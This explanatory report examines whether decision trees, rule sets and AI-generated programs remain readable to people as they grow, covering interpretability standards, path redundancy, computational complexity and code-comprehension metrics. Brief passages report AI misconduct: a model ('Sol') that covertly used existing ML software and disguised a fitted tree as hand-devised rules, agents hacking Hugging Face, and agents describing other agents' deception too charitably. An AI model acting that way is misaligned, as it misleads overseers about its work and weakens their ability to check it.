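# Whether generated programs and rule sets stay readable to humans at useful sizes

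## What are these artifacts, and what is a person meant to do by reading them?

A machine-learning model turns inputs into decisions, such as a loan application into an approval or refusal, or a robot's sensor readings into a movement. Many of the strongest models are black boxes, meaning a person cannot follow how they work inside. A large neural network computes its answer from millions or billions of numbers that mean little individually, and a large tree ensemble adds up the outputs of hundreds of small models. Researchers have also long built models that people can read, such as trees of questions, lists of rules and short programs.

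Language models have made readable decision trees, rule sets and programs much easier to produce. Instead of asking a language model to decide every case, a developer can ask it once for a program that makes the decisions, then deploy only the program. The language model is still opaque, but it takes no part in the decisions. This report calls the finished tree, rule set or program the artifact, to distinguish it from the system that produced it. How much anyone gains from this approach depends on whether a person can read the artifact, and so in large part on how long it is.

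### One loan policy in several forms

Suppose a lender knows three things about each applicant: whether the applicant offers collateral (C), has a past default (D) and has a high income (I). Each of these is a condition, a single test on an input. A rule joins one or more conditions to a decision. Here is a lending policy as a decision set, whose rules have no order:

- approve if C
- approve if I and not D
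- otherwise refuse

*Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines a decision set as a collection of pairs (s, c), where s is one or more conditions joined by "and", and c is a class label such as "approve". An input that satisfies exactly one s receives the matching label. An input that satisfies none receives a default label, and an input that satisfies several goes to a tie-breaking function. Whoever builds the set chooses the default and the tie-break. These choices matter to a reader because one or the other decided between 14% and 22% of cases across the paper's data sets. In the loan policy, an applicant with collateral, a high income and no loan default satisfies both rules, but the rules don't conflict because both approve.

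A decision list holds rules in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides:

1. if D and not C, refuse
2. else if I, approve
3. else if C, approve
4. else refuse

Line 2 approves only the high-income applicants who get past line 1, although read alone it seems to approve all of them. Its full condition is "I, and not (D and not C)".

In a decision tree, each branching point holds one question and each end point, or leaf, holds a decision:

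```
C?
  yes: approve
  no:  D?
         yes: refuse
         no:  I?
                yes: approve
                no:  refuse
```

This tree has four leaves and a depth of three, since the longest route passes three questions.

Finally, a decision table gives each combination of answers its own row. Three yes/no inputs make 2³ = 8 rows and ten would make 1,024, so people usually merge rows where an input makes no difference. The full table for the loan policy below also shows, for each row, which part of each other form determines its result.

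| C | D | I | Set | List | Tree | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | first rule | line 2 | leaf after C | approve |
| yes | yes | no | first rule | line 3 | leaf after C | approve |
| yes | no | yes | both rules | line 2 | leaf after C | approve |
| yes | no | no | first rule | line 3 | leaf after C | approve |
| no | yes | yes | default | line 1 | leaf after D | refuse |
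| no | yes | no | default | line 1 | leaf after D | refuse |
| no | no | yes | second rule | line 2 | leaf after I | approve |
| no | no | no | default | line 4 | leaf after I | refuse |

The set, the list and the tree agree on every row, so they are one policy in three notations. Lakkaraju and colleagues point out that decision sets, lists and trees have equal expressive power in general. However, a policy that is short in one form can be long in another.

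An ordinary program can express the same policy in a line of Python, `return C or (I and not D)`, and can also use loops, memory and arithmetic. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the source code of various games and simulators and had it write control programs for them. In one program for the combat game StarCraft, a ranged unit retreats when the nearest visible melee enemy comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 for a few steps after the unit has fired. A patient reader can follow this rule and judge whether it is sensible.

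However, a program is not necessarily readable. For a simulated running robot, the same agent built a controller on kernel ridge regression, a statistical method that predicts an action by comparing the current state with recorded ones. The controller is code, but its behaviour depends on fitted numbers rather than rules. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, even wrote out small neural networks in plain Python as sequences of arithmetic operations.

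Some artifacts combine these forms. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia, 2025) presents learned decision trees in which each question calls a function written by a language model. The trees were often competitive with neural networks on chess positions, images and text. A reader sees a short label at each branching point but may have to read a lot of code to learn what it means.

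### Why deploy the artifact instead of the black box?

Doctors, judges and teachers make important decisions, and the older argument, made by Lakkaraju and colleagues, is that these experts can criticise, refine and eventually trust a model they can read. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) goes further, arguing that when a language model produces source code instead of results, the code itself serves as the explanation. Analysts can inspect, test and repair the code, and after validation it runs the same way every time. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) applies this to venture capital, where investors screen startup founders. One call to a language model produces the decision logic for all candidates, whereas asking about each founder separately costs more with every case and may give answers that vary from run to run.

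Repeatability is a gain, but it doesn't make the logic right. If the language model invents a false regularity while writing the code, the program will apply it to everyone, every time. *Metadata-Driven AI* argues that any such mistake is now a programming error, which someone can find and fix. That may be so, but then the whole benefit depends on someone reading and testing the code well enough to find the mistake.

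Generated programs can also be attractive because they are cheap and fast to run. *AutoHarness* (2026) used the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash to write complete Python players for 16 one-player text games. The programs cost almost nothing to run, while playing the same games with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at two levels of reasoning effort cost about $640. The programs did better than GPT-5.2 at the higher level in three games, did worse in five and tied in eight. The Atari controllers in *Code to Control* (2026) took less time per decision than the neural network they were compared with. Nobody has to read the code to get these savings, so a team could adopt a generated program because it is cheap and never find out whether it is readable.

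The swap can also reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues' programs beat baselines trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) without a model of the environment in 15 of 16 tasks that allowed live practice. With only recorded data to work from, the programs fell behind on precise physical control. They averaged 59.9 on simulated walking and running, against 80.6 for the best learned method, and 17.4 on robot-hand tasks, against 34.8.

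Readable artifacts are also useful for overseeing AI systems. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. To classify the messages from OpenAI's agents, METR's researchers worked with AI agents to design simple text patterns instead of having AI classify the messages directly. The same investigation had found that language-model agents described other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably. Text patterns can also be wrong, but anyone can check them against the messages.

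Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon propose the most ambitious version on the forum LessWrong. They want to replace neural networks with plain code that a language model writes and improves in small steps, with each change reviewed as software teams review one another's work. They describe their reasoning as armchair speculation, and they concede that "the code might be huge", so that auditing it would need help from AI. A commenter raised a different difficulty, citing the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. The commenter argued that if the author of the code is clever and untrustworthy, guarding fully against malice means guarding against every bug.

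### Three jobs for a reader

"Reading the model" can mean at least three tasks: following one case, finding a fault, and ruling out a behaviour on all inputs. Someone who can do one of these tasks with an artifact may be unable to do another with the same artifact.

Following one case means working out why this applicant got this answer. In the loan tree, an applicant with collateral reaches a leaf after one question, and the rest of the tree can stay unread. The saving grows with size. A balanced tree with 128 leaves contains 127 questions, yet any one case passes only seven of them. A list requires every line from the top down to the one that applies. A set is uneven in this respect: one matching rule is enough to explain an approval under the loan policy, but to confirm a refusal the reader must check that no rule matches. Kohler and colleagues build this difference into their method.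 They use the time a program needs to compute one action as a stand-in for the effort of following a case, and the program's size in bytes for the effort of reading all of it. (Whether a reader must be able to work through the whole model by hand, which is simulatability, or only to state what each part means, which is decomposability, is a further dispute.)

To find a fault, a reader needs to know what the decisions ought to be, and the artifact does not contain that knowledge. Suppose a loan officer knows that collateral from people with a past default often turns out to be worthless. On reading "approve if C", the officer can see that the rule ignores D, even before any bad loan has come to light. Once a bad decision has come to light, the reader only has to follow that one case and repair the rule responsible. The coding agent of Zhang and colleagues did this for a simulated two-legged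 walker that kept toppling forward. It examined the falls and lowered one speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, and in the run that the paper illustrates, the walker then stayed upright to the time limit. The episode shows how local a repair can be, but not whether a person would have found it, because the agent was reading code it had written itself.

When no failure has been reported, a fault could be on any line, and finding one doesn't show that it was the only one. A reviewer might also care about some facts that aren't in the text. Kumar and colleagues asked coding agents to devise classification rules by examining examples. In 10 of 24 runs, OpenAI's model Sol installed existing machine-learning software instead. In one of those runs, it fitted a decision tree and copied the branches out as ordinary if/then rules. The submitted classifier looked just like what the researchers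 had asked for, and they discovered from the computing environment's logs that Sol had used the software.

Ruling out a behaviour is the most demanding task. Suppose the lender wants to be sure that no applicant with a past default and no collateral can ever get a loan. This claim covers every possible input, so the reader has to check every part of the artifact that could break it. The loan tree has two approving leaves. One requires collateral (C) and the other requires no past default (not D), so neither can approve such an applicant. In the rule set, the reader has to check both approving rules and the default outcome.

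Suppose a reader has carefully checked thirty-nine of a set's forty rules. If the last one is "approve if the applicant is an existing customer", the assurance is false even though everything the reader concluded about the other rules is true. Good structure can spare some of the work. In a tree that begins with C, a reader checking a claim about applicants without collateral can skip the whole "yes" branch, but must still know that the branch is there and what leads into it. In an example from Kohler and colleagues, the question is whether the program for a simulated moon lander would push the craft downwards in any state close to the ground. One such state is enough to answer yes, but answering no requires ruling out every state close to the ground, which watching a thousand safe landings does not do.

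### How large real artifacts are

The loan policy fits on a few lines, and some real artifacts are not much longer. Lakkaraju and colleagues compared four rule-learning methods on records of about 150,000 patients with six groups of diseases. The methods produced models of 11, 12, 32 and 38 rules.

The rule sets that Kumar and colleagues obtained from language models fall in a similar range. Their procedure shows the model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for a single rule as a Python function. It scores the rule on all the training data, keeps or rejects it, and then gives more weight to examples that the rules so far do not explain. One rule for predicting an income above $50,000 had four conditions: married, at least 13 on the data's education scale, at least 40 working hours a week, and at least 30 years old. The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the setting,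 though in one setting individual rule sets ranged from 1 rule to 74. Each rule also has a numerical weight, and the prediction depends on the total weight of the rules that match, so a reader has to add up the weights to work out a prediction. For the harder task of extracting one clinical value from a patient's notes, the median artifact was about 80 lines of code.

Decision trees that control games and robots can be larger. Kohler and colleagues fitted trees at five size settings, from 4 to 128 nodes. Ordinary software is much larger still. The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, has about half a million lines.

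Gédéon and Segerie give reasons to think that a program need not grow much longer as it becomes more capable. The chess engine Stockfish gained more than 700 points of playing strength in the years before it adopted a neural network, while its code stayed about the same length. For a general system, though, they use Apple's macOS as a size comparison, at 100 million lines. They estimate that a person who learned one new concept a minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million concepts, which at ten lines each would also make 100 million lines. They take this as a sign that automated coders could write such a program. A person reading ten lines a minute would need about 19 years without sleep to read it.

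## Must a reader follow the whole model, or only understand its parts?

Nobody can hold a program of 100 million lines in mind, but engineers already maintain large software one part at a time. Whether understanding each part is enough depends on what counts as readable. Researchers have proposed several standards, and a program or rule set can meet one while failing another.

### Lipton's standards

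Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant by it. He separated three meanings:

- A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time.
- A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A question in a decision tree, for instance, might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.
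- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the method that learned the model. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on new data. Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep learning.

Algorithmic transparency is useful to someone who will have to retrain a model, such as a lender that refits its model every month and wants to know in advance that the next version will behave well. It helps much less with a finished model, so it serves none of the three jobs of reading (following a case, finding a fault and ruling out a behaviour). A program written by a language model can meet the other two standards even though the language model is opaque, because those standards apply only to the program. The term is also used differently now. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it to mean that the mathematical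 process from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is a property of the model and not of the way it was learned.

Lipton noticed that simulatability could mean either that the whole model is small or that the calculation for any one input is short. The two measures that Kohler and colleagues use, program size and time per action, correspond to these. A large tree can still have short calculations, because each input follows only one path, whereas in a linear model the calculation grows with the model because every input uses every weight.

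In the balanced tree with 128 leaves, a case passes seven of the 127 questions. A tiny neural network with three inputs, two intermediate units and one output has 11 numbers, and working through a case takes eight multiplications and a few additions. Following one case takes about the same effort in both, but the whole network is much easier to go through than the whole tree. A network this small can't do everything the tree can, so the comparison is only about reading effort. It still makes sense of Lipton's claim that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

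Lipton conceded that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thought human limits were tight enough that people could disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. He concluded that linear models, rule sets and trees are not inherently interpretable, because any of them can grow too big. The survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) also says that a person could not work out the decision by thought alone if there were a very large number of rules, even simple ones. A common remedy is to cap the depth of a tree, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* does. This keeps each path short, but a cap of ten questions still allows 1,024 leaves.

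### Where the standards come apart

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable. This seems wrong under Lipton's definitions. A tree with the single question "is x17 above 0.3?" is easy to simulate, but if nobody knows what x17 measures, the question has no intuitive explanation. Lipton says that requiring decomposability disqualifies some models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs.

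For generated programs, the opposite problem matters more: a reader can understand every part but not follow the whole. A lending program of 1,000 lines might be divided into 40 clear functions, one to calculate the monthly repayment, another to compare the applicant's address with a fraud register, and so on. A reader can say what every function does, so the program is decomposable. But if most applications pass through most of the functions, hardly anyone could work out the decision for a given applicant by hand, so the program is not simulatable.

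The best argument for decomposability is that understanding the parts is often enough to find a fault. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and assigned a lower risk to those who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who can read that part of the model will see the danger without simulating the whole model.

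Simulatability is a better standard for following one case, at least when it requires only that the calculation be short. When it limits the model's total size, it is useful for ruling out a behaviour, since someone who has worked through the whole model can say that it contains no other rule. Simulatability is also fairly easy to test by asking people to predict outputs. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this with mathematical formulas. It tested decomposability separately, by asking how a formula behaves when one variable moves through an interval, and noted that no agreed protocol exists for measuring either property.

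### The algorithm, the code and the run

Lipton was writing about learned models, while Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, looks at scientific software and distinguishes three things a person can know about a program. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened in a particular run, including the data and hardware involved.

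The loan policy illustrates all three. Its algorithm approves anyone with collateral, and anyone else who has a high income and no past default. Its code is the Python line `return C or (I and not D)`. Suppose an applicant has a high income but no collateral, and the field for past defaults arrives empty. Python treats an empty value as false, so `not D` is true and the applicant gets the loan. The policy is sensible and the line carries it out correctly for every yes/no input, but the lender has approved someone whose record it never saw. Only someone who knows the field was empty in that run can explain the decision.

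Each kind of knowledge supports a different claim. Someone who knows the algorithm can say what the policy is and criticise it. Someone who knows the code can say which lines produce a given behaviour, which is necessary for a repair, and whether any other lines could override them. Someone who knows the run can say why a particular applicant got a particular answer. Creel argues that having one kind of knowledge doesn't guarantee having another. Climate models, for example, accumulate local patches that make the software work for no principled reason, so a model can appear to follow a tidy algorithm that its patches have altered. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics, which reading the code would not reveal.

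Creel also objects to Lipton's definition of simulatability. If stepping through one calculation were enough, a program would count as transparent as soon as somebody traced its simplest path, such as one that immediately prints an error message. Lipton may have meant that a person must be able to follow every path. But to know that you have followed every path, you need to know how the program's parts relate, and Creel thinks this knowledge is what matters. Her objection also applies to anyone who infers from a few easy cases that they understand a large program or rule set.

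### Clear parts can interact

Decomposability also has limits here, because a reader can understand each part and still miss how the parts work together. Suppose one function in the lending program returns an applicant's monthly income, and another approves applicants whose income is at least 40,000, a threshold meant for annual income. Each function is clear and does what its author intended, but together they reject nearly everyone. The second line of the loan policy's decision list was a milder case, since its meaning depends on the line above.

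Learned weights can mislead in the same way. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Vulnerable people are presumably more likely to get vaccinated, so without those inputs the weight can be positive, and a reader who looks at it alone may naturally but wrongly conclude that vaccination raises risk.

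One defence is to hold the explanations to a stricter standard. If the description of the first function gives income in dollars per month and that of the second gives it in dollars per year, a reader can catch the mismatch without reading the other 38 functions. Creel discusses a standard of this sort from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wanted each step of a computation to be acceptable both individually and in combination with the others. The second requirement is harder to meet, because when a result depends on many parts acting at once, as in a neural network, a reader can know what every unit calculates and still not know how much each contributed.

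Experts miss interactions in ordinary software too. Creel describes how cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation with two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB. They discovered previously unknown coding errors in packages that scientists had been relying on because the two outputs disagreed, not because they read each part more carefully.

### Do trees explain themselves?

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) argues that even in decision trees, which look like the safest case, the path from the top to a leaf often includes more conditions than are needed to explain the decision. The paper calls a path redundant if some of its conditions already guarantee the answer, whatever values the other inputs take.

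In the loan tree, one path reads "no C, no D, no I, refuse". The condition "no D" is needless, since an applicant with neither collateral nor a high income is refused with or without a past default. If the lender reports the whole path as the reason, the applicant may wrongly suppose that a clean record counted towards the refusal. In the path "no C, no D, I, approve", the condition "no C" is needless, because an applicant with a high income and no past default is approved with or without collateral. So two of the four paths in this very small tree contain a needless condition.

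Rearranging the tree wouldn't help. The shortest sufficient reasons for approval are "C" and "I and not D", and some applicants satisfy both. Every applicant follows exactly one path through a tree, so at least one path needs an extra condition to exclude those applicants. Izza and colleagues prove that, in general, a tree is free of redundancy only if its decisions can be written as rules that never overlap and contain no superfluous condition, which is possible for few policies.

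The number of unnecessary conditions on a decision tree's path can grow with the tree's depth. Suppose a lender approves anyone who offers at least one of ten kinds of security. Any correct tree has to check them one after another, so one of its paths has nine "no" answers followed by a "yes". That path has ten conditions, but the last one alone is enough for approval. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of conditions, even in the smallest possible tree.

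They also found redundancy in real trees. One published tree, built by a method that aims for small, readable results, had a path with five conditions where two would do. Across the published trees of this kind that they examined, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. With a commercial tool limited to six questions per path, the share varied by data set: 86% of 22 paths on data about cars, 33% of 42 on census data about income, and none of 61 on handwritten digits. Bigger trees tend to have a higher share of redundant paths. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports that, on mortality data, 8% of 56 paths were redundant in a tree of depth six, compared with 61% of 433 paths in a tree of depth 26. Different tools built those two trees, so depth may not account for the whole difference.

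A computer can easily remove needless conditions from a path. The program drops each condition in turn and checks whether the remaining ones allow any leaf with a different answer. If they do, it restores the condition. On the refusal path, it can remove "no D" because doing so doesn't allow an approval, but it must keep "no I" because dropping that condition would.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not be called interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. Their conclusion depends heavily on that definition, because a redundant path is still a correct record of how the tree reached its answer, and a person can follow it. But the path alone doesn't show whether each feature the tree tested made a difference to the answer. To be sure of that, the reader has to know about the other branches or trust a program that has checked them, so even a very readable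 path only partly explains its own case.

### Which questions are easy to compute?

Some researchers set human readers aside and ask how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about a model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied four such questions, for models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. Take the applicant with no collateral, no past default and no high income, whom the loan policy refuses:

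- **Smallest change:** can changing at most k inputs reverse the decision? Here one change is enough, either to collateral or to income.
- **Checking a reason:** do these particular facts guarantee the decision? "No C and no I" does, and "no C" alone does not.
- **Shortest reason:** do any k or fewer facts guarantee the decision? Two do, and no single fact does.
- **Counting:** if some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval? With only "no C" fixed, one of the four combinations does.

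Computer scientists classify such problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube, and such problems are conventionally called easy. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one, and most researchers believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but proving that none exists is believed to be hard. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is believed to stay hard even for a machine that could answer any NP question instantly. A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP problem, rather than finding just one.

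| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Shortest reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Every question is easier to answer for trees than for neural networks, which fits the common belief that trees are more interpretable. Every question except counting is also easier for linear models than for networks. Neither trees nor linear models are easier overall. The shortest reason is easy to find in a linear model because each input changes the total by a fixed amount, so a program can take the inputs with the largest effects. It is harder to find in a tree, where how much one condition matters depends on which others are kept. Counting is easy in a tree because a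 program can add up the totals from the leaves to the top, but in a linear model it amounts to counting all the combinations of weights that reach a threshold. Barceló and colleagues also showed, under an unproven assumption and for networks with limited numerical precision, that the smallest change is harder to find in a network of 36 layers than in one of six. Others have since applied the approach to tree ensembles, in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), and to models that add up separate effects, in *Additive Models Explained* (2025).

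Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the worst case, depend on which questions one picks, and don't measure human understanding. The growth is also relative to the size of the model. For the policy "approve if at least ten of these 19 conditions hold", a linear model needs 19 equal weights and a threshold. The smallest decision tree has 184,756 leaves, because reaching an approving leaf takes ten "yes" answers, reaching a refusing leaf takes ten "no" answers, and in each case there are 92,378 ways to choose the ten conditions. A method that is fast relative to the size of the tree still has a huge tree to process, and a person would do far better to read the linear model.

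These results apply most directly to ruling out a behaviour. For example, to rule out approving applicants with a past default and no collateral, the lender must check whether "D and no C" guarantees a refusal, which is an instance of checking a reason. This problem is coNP-complete for a neural network. For a tree, a computer only has to check whether any leaf that such an applicant could reach is an approval, which is quick even when the tree is too large for a person to read.

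## How is complexity measured, and do the measures predict understanding?

Researchers have to decide what to count before they can say how large an artifact can grow before people fail to read it. In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021) cite a tally of 226 studies between 2010 and 2015 that proposed or analysed nearly 300 measures for code alone.

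### Measuring trees and rule sets

The usual measures of a decision tree's complexity are the number of leaves and the depth. If every question has two possible answers, a tree with L leaves has L − 1 questions.

Rule sets have more dimensions of complexity. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, list the number of rules, the length of the longest rule, the number of input variables the rules mention, the number of values each variable can take, and the overlap between rules. For two rules r and s, overlap is the share of all N inputs that satisfy both, or |cover(r) ∩ cover(s)| / N. In the loan policy's decision set, one of the eight combinations of answers satisfies both rules, so the overlap is 1/8.

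These measures describe the artifact as written. Operations per prediction describes the work on one case, and its average is the sum over all inputs x of p(x) × ops(x), where p(x) is how common the input is and ops(x) is the number of steps it needs. Here are the scores for the three forms of the loan policy, if a reader checks conditions from left to right and stops once the answer is certain, and if all eight combinations are equally common:

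| Form | Parts | Conditions written | Longest rule or path | Average tests per case | Most tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set | 2 rules and a default | 3 | 2 | 1.75 | 3 |
| List | 3 rules and a default | 4 | 2 | 2.625 | 4 |
| Tree | 4 leaves | 3 | 3 | 1.75 | 3 |

All three forms make identical decisions, yet the list looks the most complex by most of these counts. The ranking by average number of tests depends on who applies. If only one applicant in ten offers collateral, the average rises to 2.35 for the set and the tree and falls to 2.325 for the list, slightly fewer than the others. Writing the tree out as one rule per leaf also changes its count, giving four rules with nine conditions in total, three times as many conditions as the tree itself contains.

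### Measuring code

The simplest measure of code is the number of lines. Maurice Halstead's measures, from the 1970s, count words and symbols instead. Operators are the parts that do something, such as `return` or `and`, and operands are the things they act on, such as `C`. With n₁ different operators, n₂ different operands, and N₁ and N₂ appearances of each in total:

- volume = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)
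- difficulty = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)
- effort = volume × difficulty

Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity counts the independent routes through a program. If you draw a function as a flowchart with N boxes and E arrows, its complexity is E − N + 2. In ordinary code, this equals the number of yes/no decisions plus one. SonarQube, a popular code checker, flags any method that scores above 10 by default.

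The company behind SonarQube introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 because it thought McCabe's measure, cyclomatic complexity, missed how hard code is to understand. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) summarises the rules. Each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop, a condition or a run of logical operators, adds one point. A nested structure adds a further point for each level of nesting, and shorthand that only condenses several statements adds nothing. In the paper's example, a loop containing a condition has a cyclomatic complexity of 2 by the paper's count, and a `switch` statement with three branches has 3. Cognitive complexity reverses the order, with the loop scoring 3 and the `switch` scoring 1.

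The loan tree shows how much this can depend on layout. A programmer could copy its shape:

```
if C:
    return True
else:
    if D:
        return False
    else:
        if I:
            return True
        else:
            return False
```

Or the programmer could put the same questions one after another:

```
if C:
    return True
if D:
    return False
if I:
    return True
return False
```

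Both programs test the same conditions in the same order and stop at the same points. The table compares them with the one-line version, `return C or (I and not D)`, and with the decision list written as a chain of `if`, `elif` and `else`. For Halstead's measures, keywords and the pair of brackets count as operators, `True` and `False` as operands, and colons don't count.

| Program | Lines | McCabe | Halstead volume | Halstead difficulty | Cognitive complexity |
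|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 | 3 | 24.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Questions in sequence | 7 | 4 | 39.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Decision list | 8 | 5 | 62.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Nested questions | 10 | 4 | 51.0 | 2.1 | 9 |

Nesting triples the cognitive complexity and leaves McCabe's score unchanged. The one-line version has the lowest volume but a higher difficulty than either version of the tree. Its McCabe score is 3 if a tool counts `and` and `or` as decisions, and 1 otherwise. Python doesn't need the brackets in that line, and deleting them lowers the volume to 19.7, although many readers would find the line harder without them.

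### How the code measures fared against people

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019) ran the broadest test, in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. They gave 63 developers up to eight pieces of Java code each, for a total of 444 evaluations. Developers first said whether they understood the code, and those who said yes answered three questions to verify it. The researchers also recorded how long they took. They compared the results with 121 measures: 105 of the code, 11 of its documentation and 5 of the developer's experience. None reliably predicted understanding. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, only one of the 121 had even a weak correlation with time, at 0.11, and the strongest correlation with developers' ratings was −0.13. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no consistent relationship.) Models that combined many measures did better but were still too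 inaccurate to be useful.

Muñoz Barón and colleagues got a better result for cognitive complexity. They collected data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 individual evaluations. The participants had done various tasks, such as working out a program's output, finding a bug or rating the code. For each outcome, the researchers averaged the results for each piece of code, correlated the averages with its cognitive complexity, and then combined the correlations across experiments:

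| Outcome | Experiments | Pieces of code | Combined correlation | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rated ease of understanding | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

People take longer over code with a high complexity score, but they don't make many more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that participants made up for harder code by spending more time on it. They could do that in an experiment with a few short programs, but a reviewer with 500 rules to check and a deadline may not have the time.

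The 0.54 should be read with caution. It averages over readers, so it describes how long a typical reader takes and would be a poor guide to any one person. The averaging may also explain part of the gap between this result and Scalabrino's. *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability* (2023) notes that the meta-analysis never compared cognitive complexity with other measures, so a plain line count might have done as well. The code was also small. In nine of the ten experiments, nothing scored above 16, and the nested version of the three-question loan policy already scores 9.

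Peitek and colleagues looked for an explanation in the brain. They put 19 students in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and gave them up to 60 seconds to work out what each of 16 Java programs would print. The programs had between 12 and 26 lines. The study covered 41 measures, including one of data flow, DepDegree, which counts the links between each use of a value and the places where the program could have set it. The researchers published the average time and the share of correct answers for each program, and from those averages one can calculate simple correlations for four of the measures:

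| Measure | Correlation with time | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 0.53 | −0.62 |
| Halstead | 0.51 | −0.45 |
| DepDegree | 0.51 | −0.36 |
| McCabe | 0.10 | −0.13 |

With only 16 programs these numbers are rough, but McCabe's measure predicts understanding badly and line count predicts it best. McCabe's measure misranks two of the 17-line programs. One calculates the average of an array and scores 3, yet only 47% of participants got it right, in 49 seconds on average. The other checks for a hurricane and scores 7, and everyone got it right in under 22 seconds.

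Peitek and colleagues concluded from the scans that the length of a program drives attention and that a large vocabulary burdens working memory. Data-flow measures were associated with higher mental demands, and a simple count of branches predicted the load better than McCabe's formula. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) describes a newer study that likewise recommends combining measures of structure with measures of data flow. But nobody seems to have found a combination that works well. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) cites models that predicted reading time from such measures with an average error of about 30%, and *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) still calls the relationship between complexity measures and human behaviour weak at best.

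Whether a measure predicts understanding also depends on the reader's task. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study of first-year students' exam answers in which cyclomatic complexity and depth of nesting correlated with how well students traced a program's output by hand, but not with how well they explained its purpose in plain English. The exam programs were tiny, but the difference makes sense, because tracing means following one case, which a person can do without knowing what the code is for.

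### What the counts leave out

Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four lines of code that fetch a cookie, log it and attach it to a web request. The lines are short and the names are sensible, so a developer would probably call the code readable. But someone who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might fail, return nothing or change something elsewhere. The difficulty comes from not knowing the library, rather than from the text itself.

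Layout also affects how quickly people can answer questions about rules. Yuan and colleagues recruited 338 people online and showed them the same 18 rules in different layouts. One question asked for the most common prediction among rules that match a person with high calcium. People took over 40 seconds per question of this kind when the rules were written as ordinary text. When the same words were lined up in columns, so that each input had its own place, they took about 18 seconds less and were at least as accurate. For questions that went from the prediction back to the conditions, they were only about 7 seconds faster with columns. None of the measures that Yuan and colleagues list for rule sets would differ between the two layouts.

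In a pilot for the experiment, which used rules derived from diabetes data, participants guessed the answers from what they already knew about age and body weight and paid little attention to the rules. The researchers had to rename the inputs after minerals to make people read them. The familiar names had made questions about the rules much easier to answer without making participants read more carefully.

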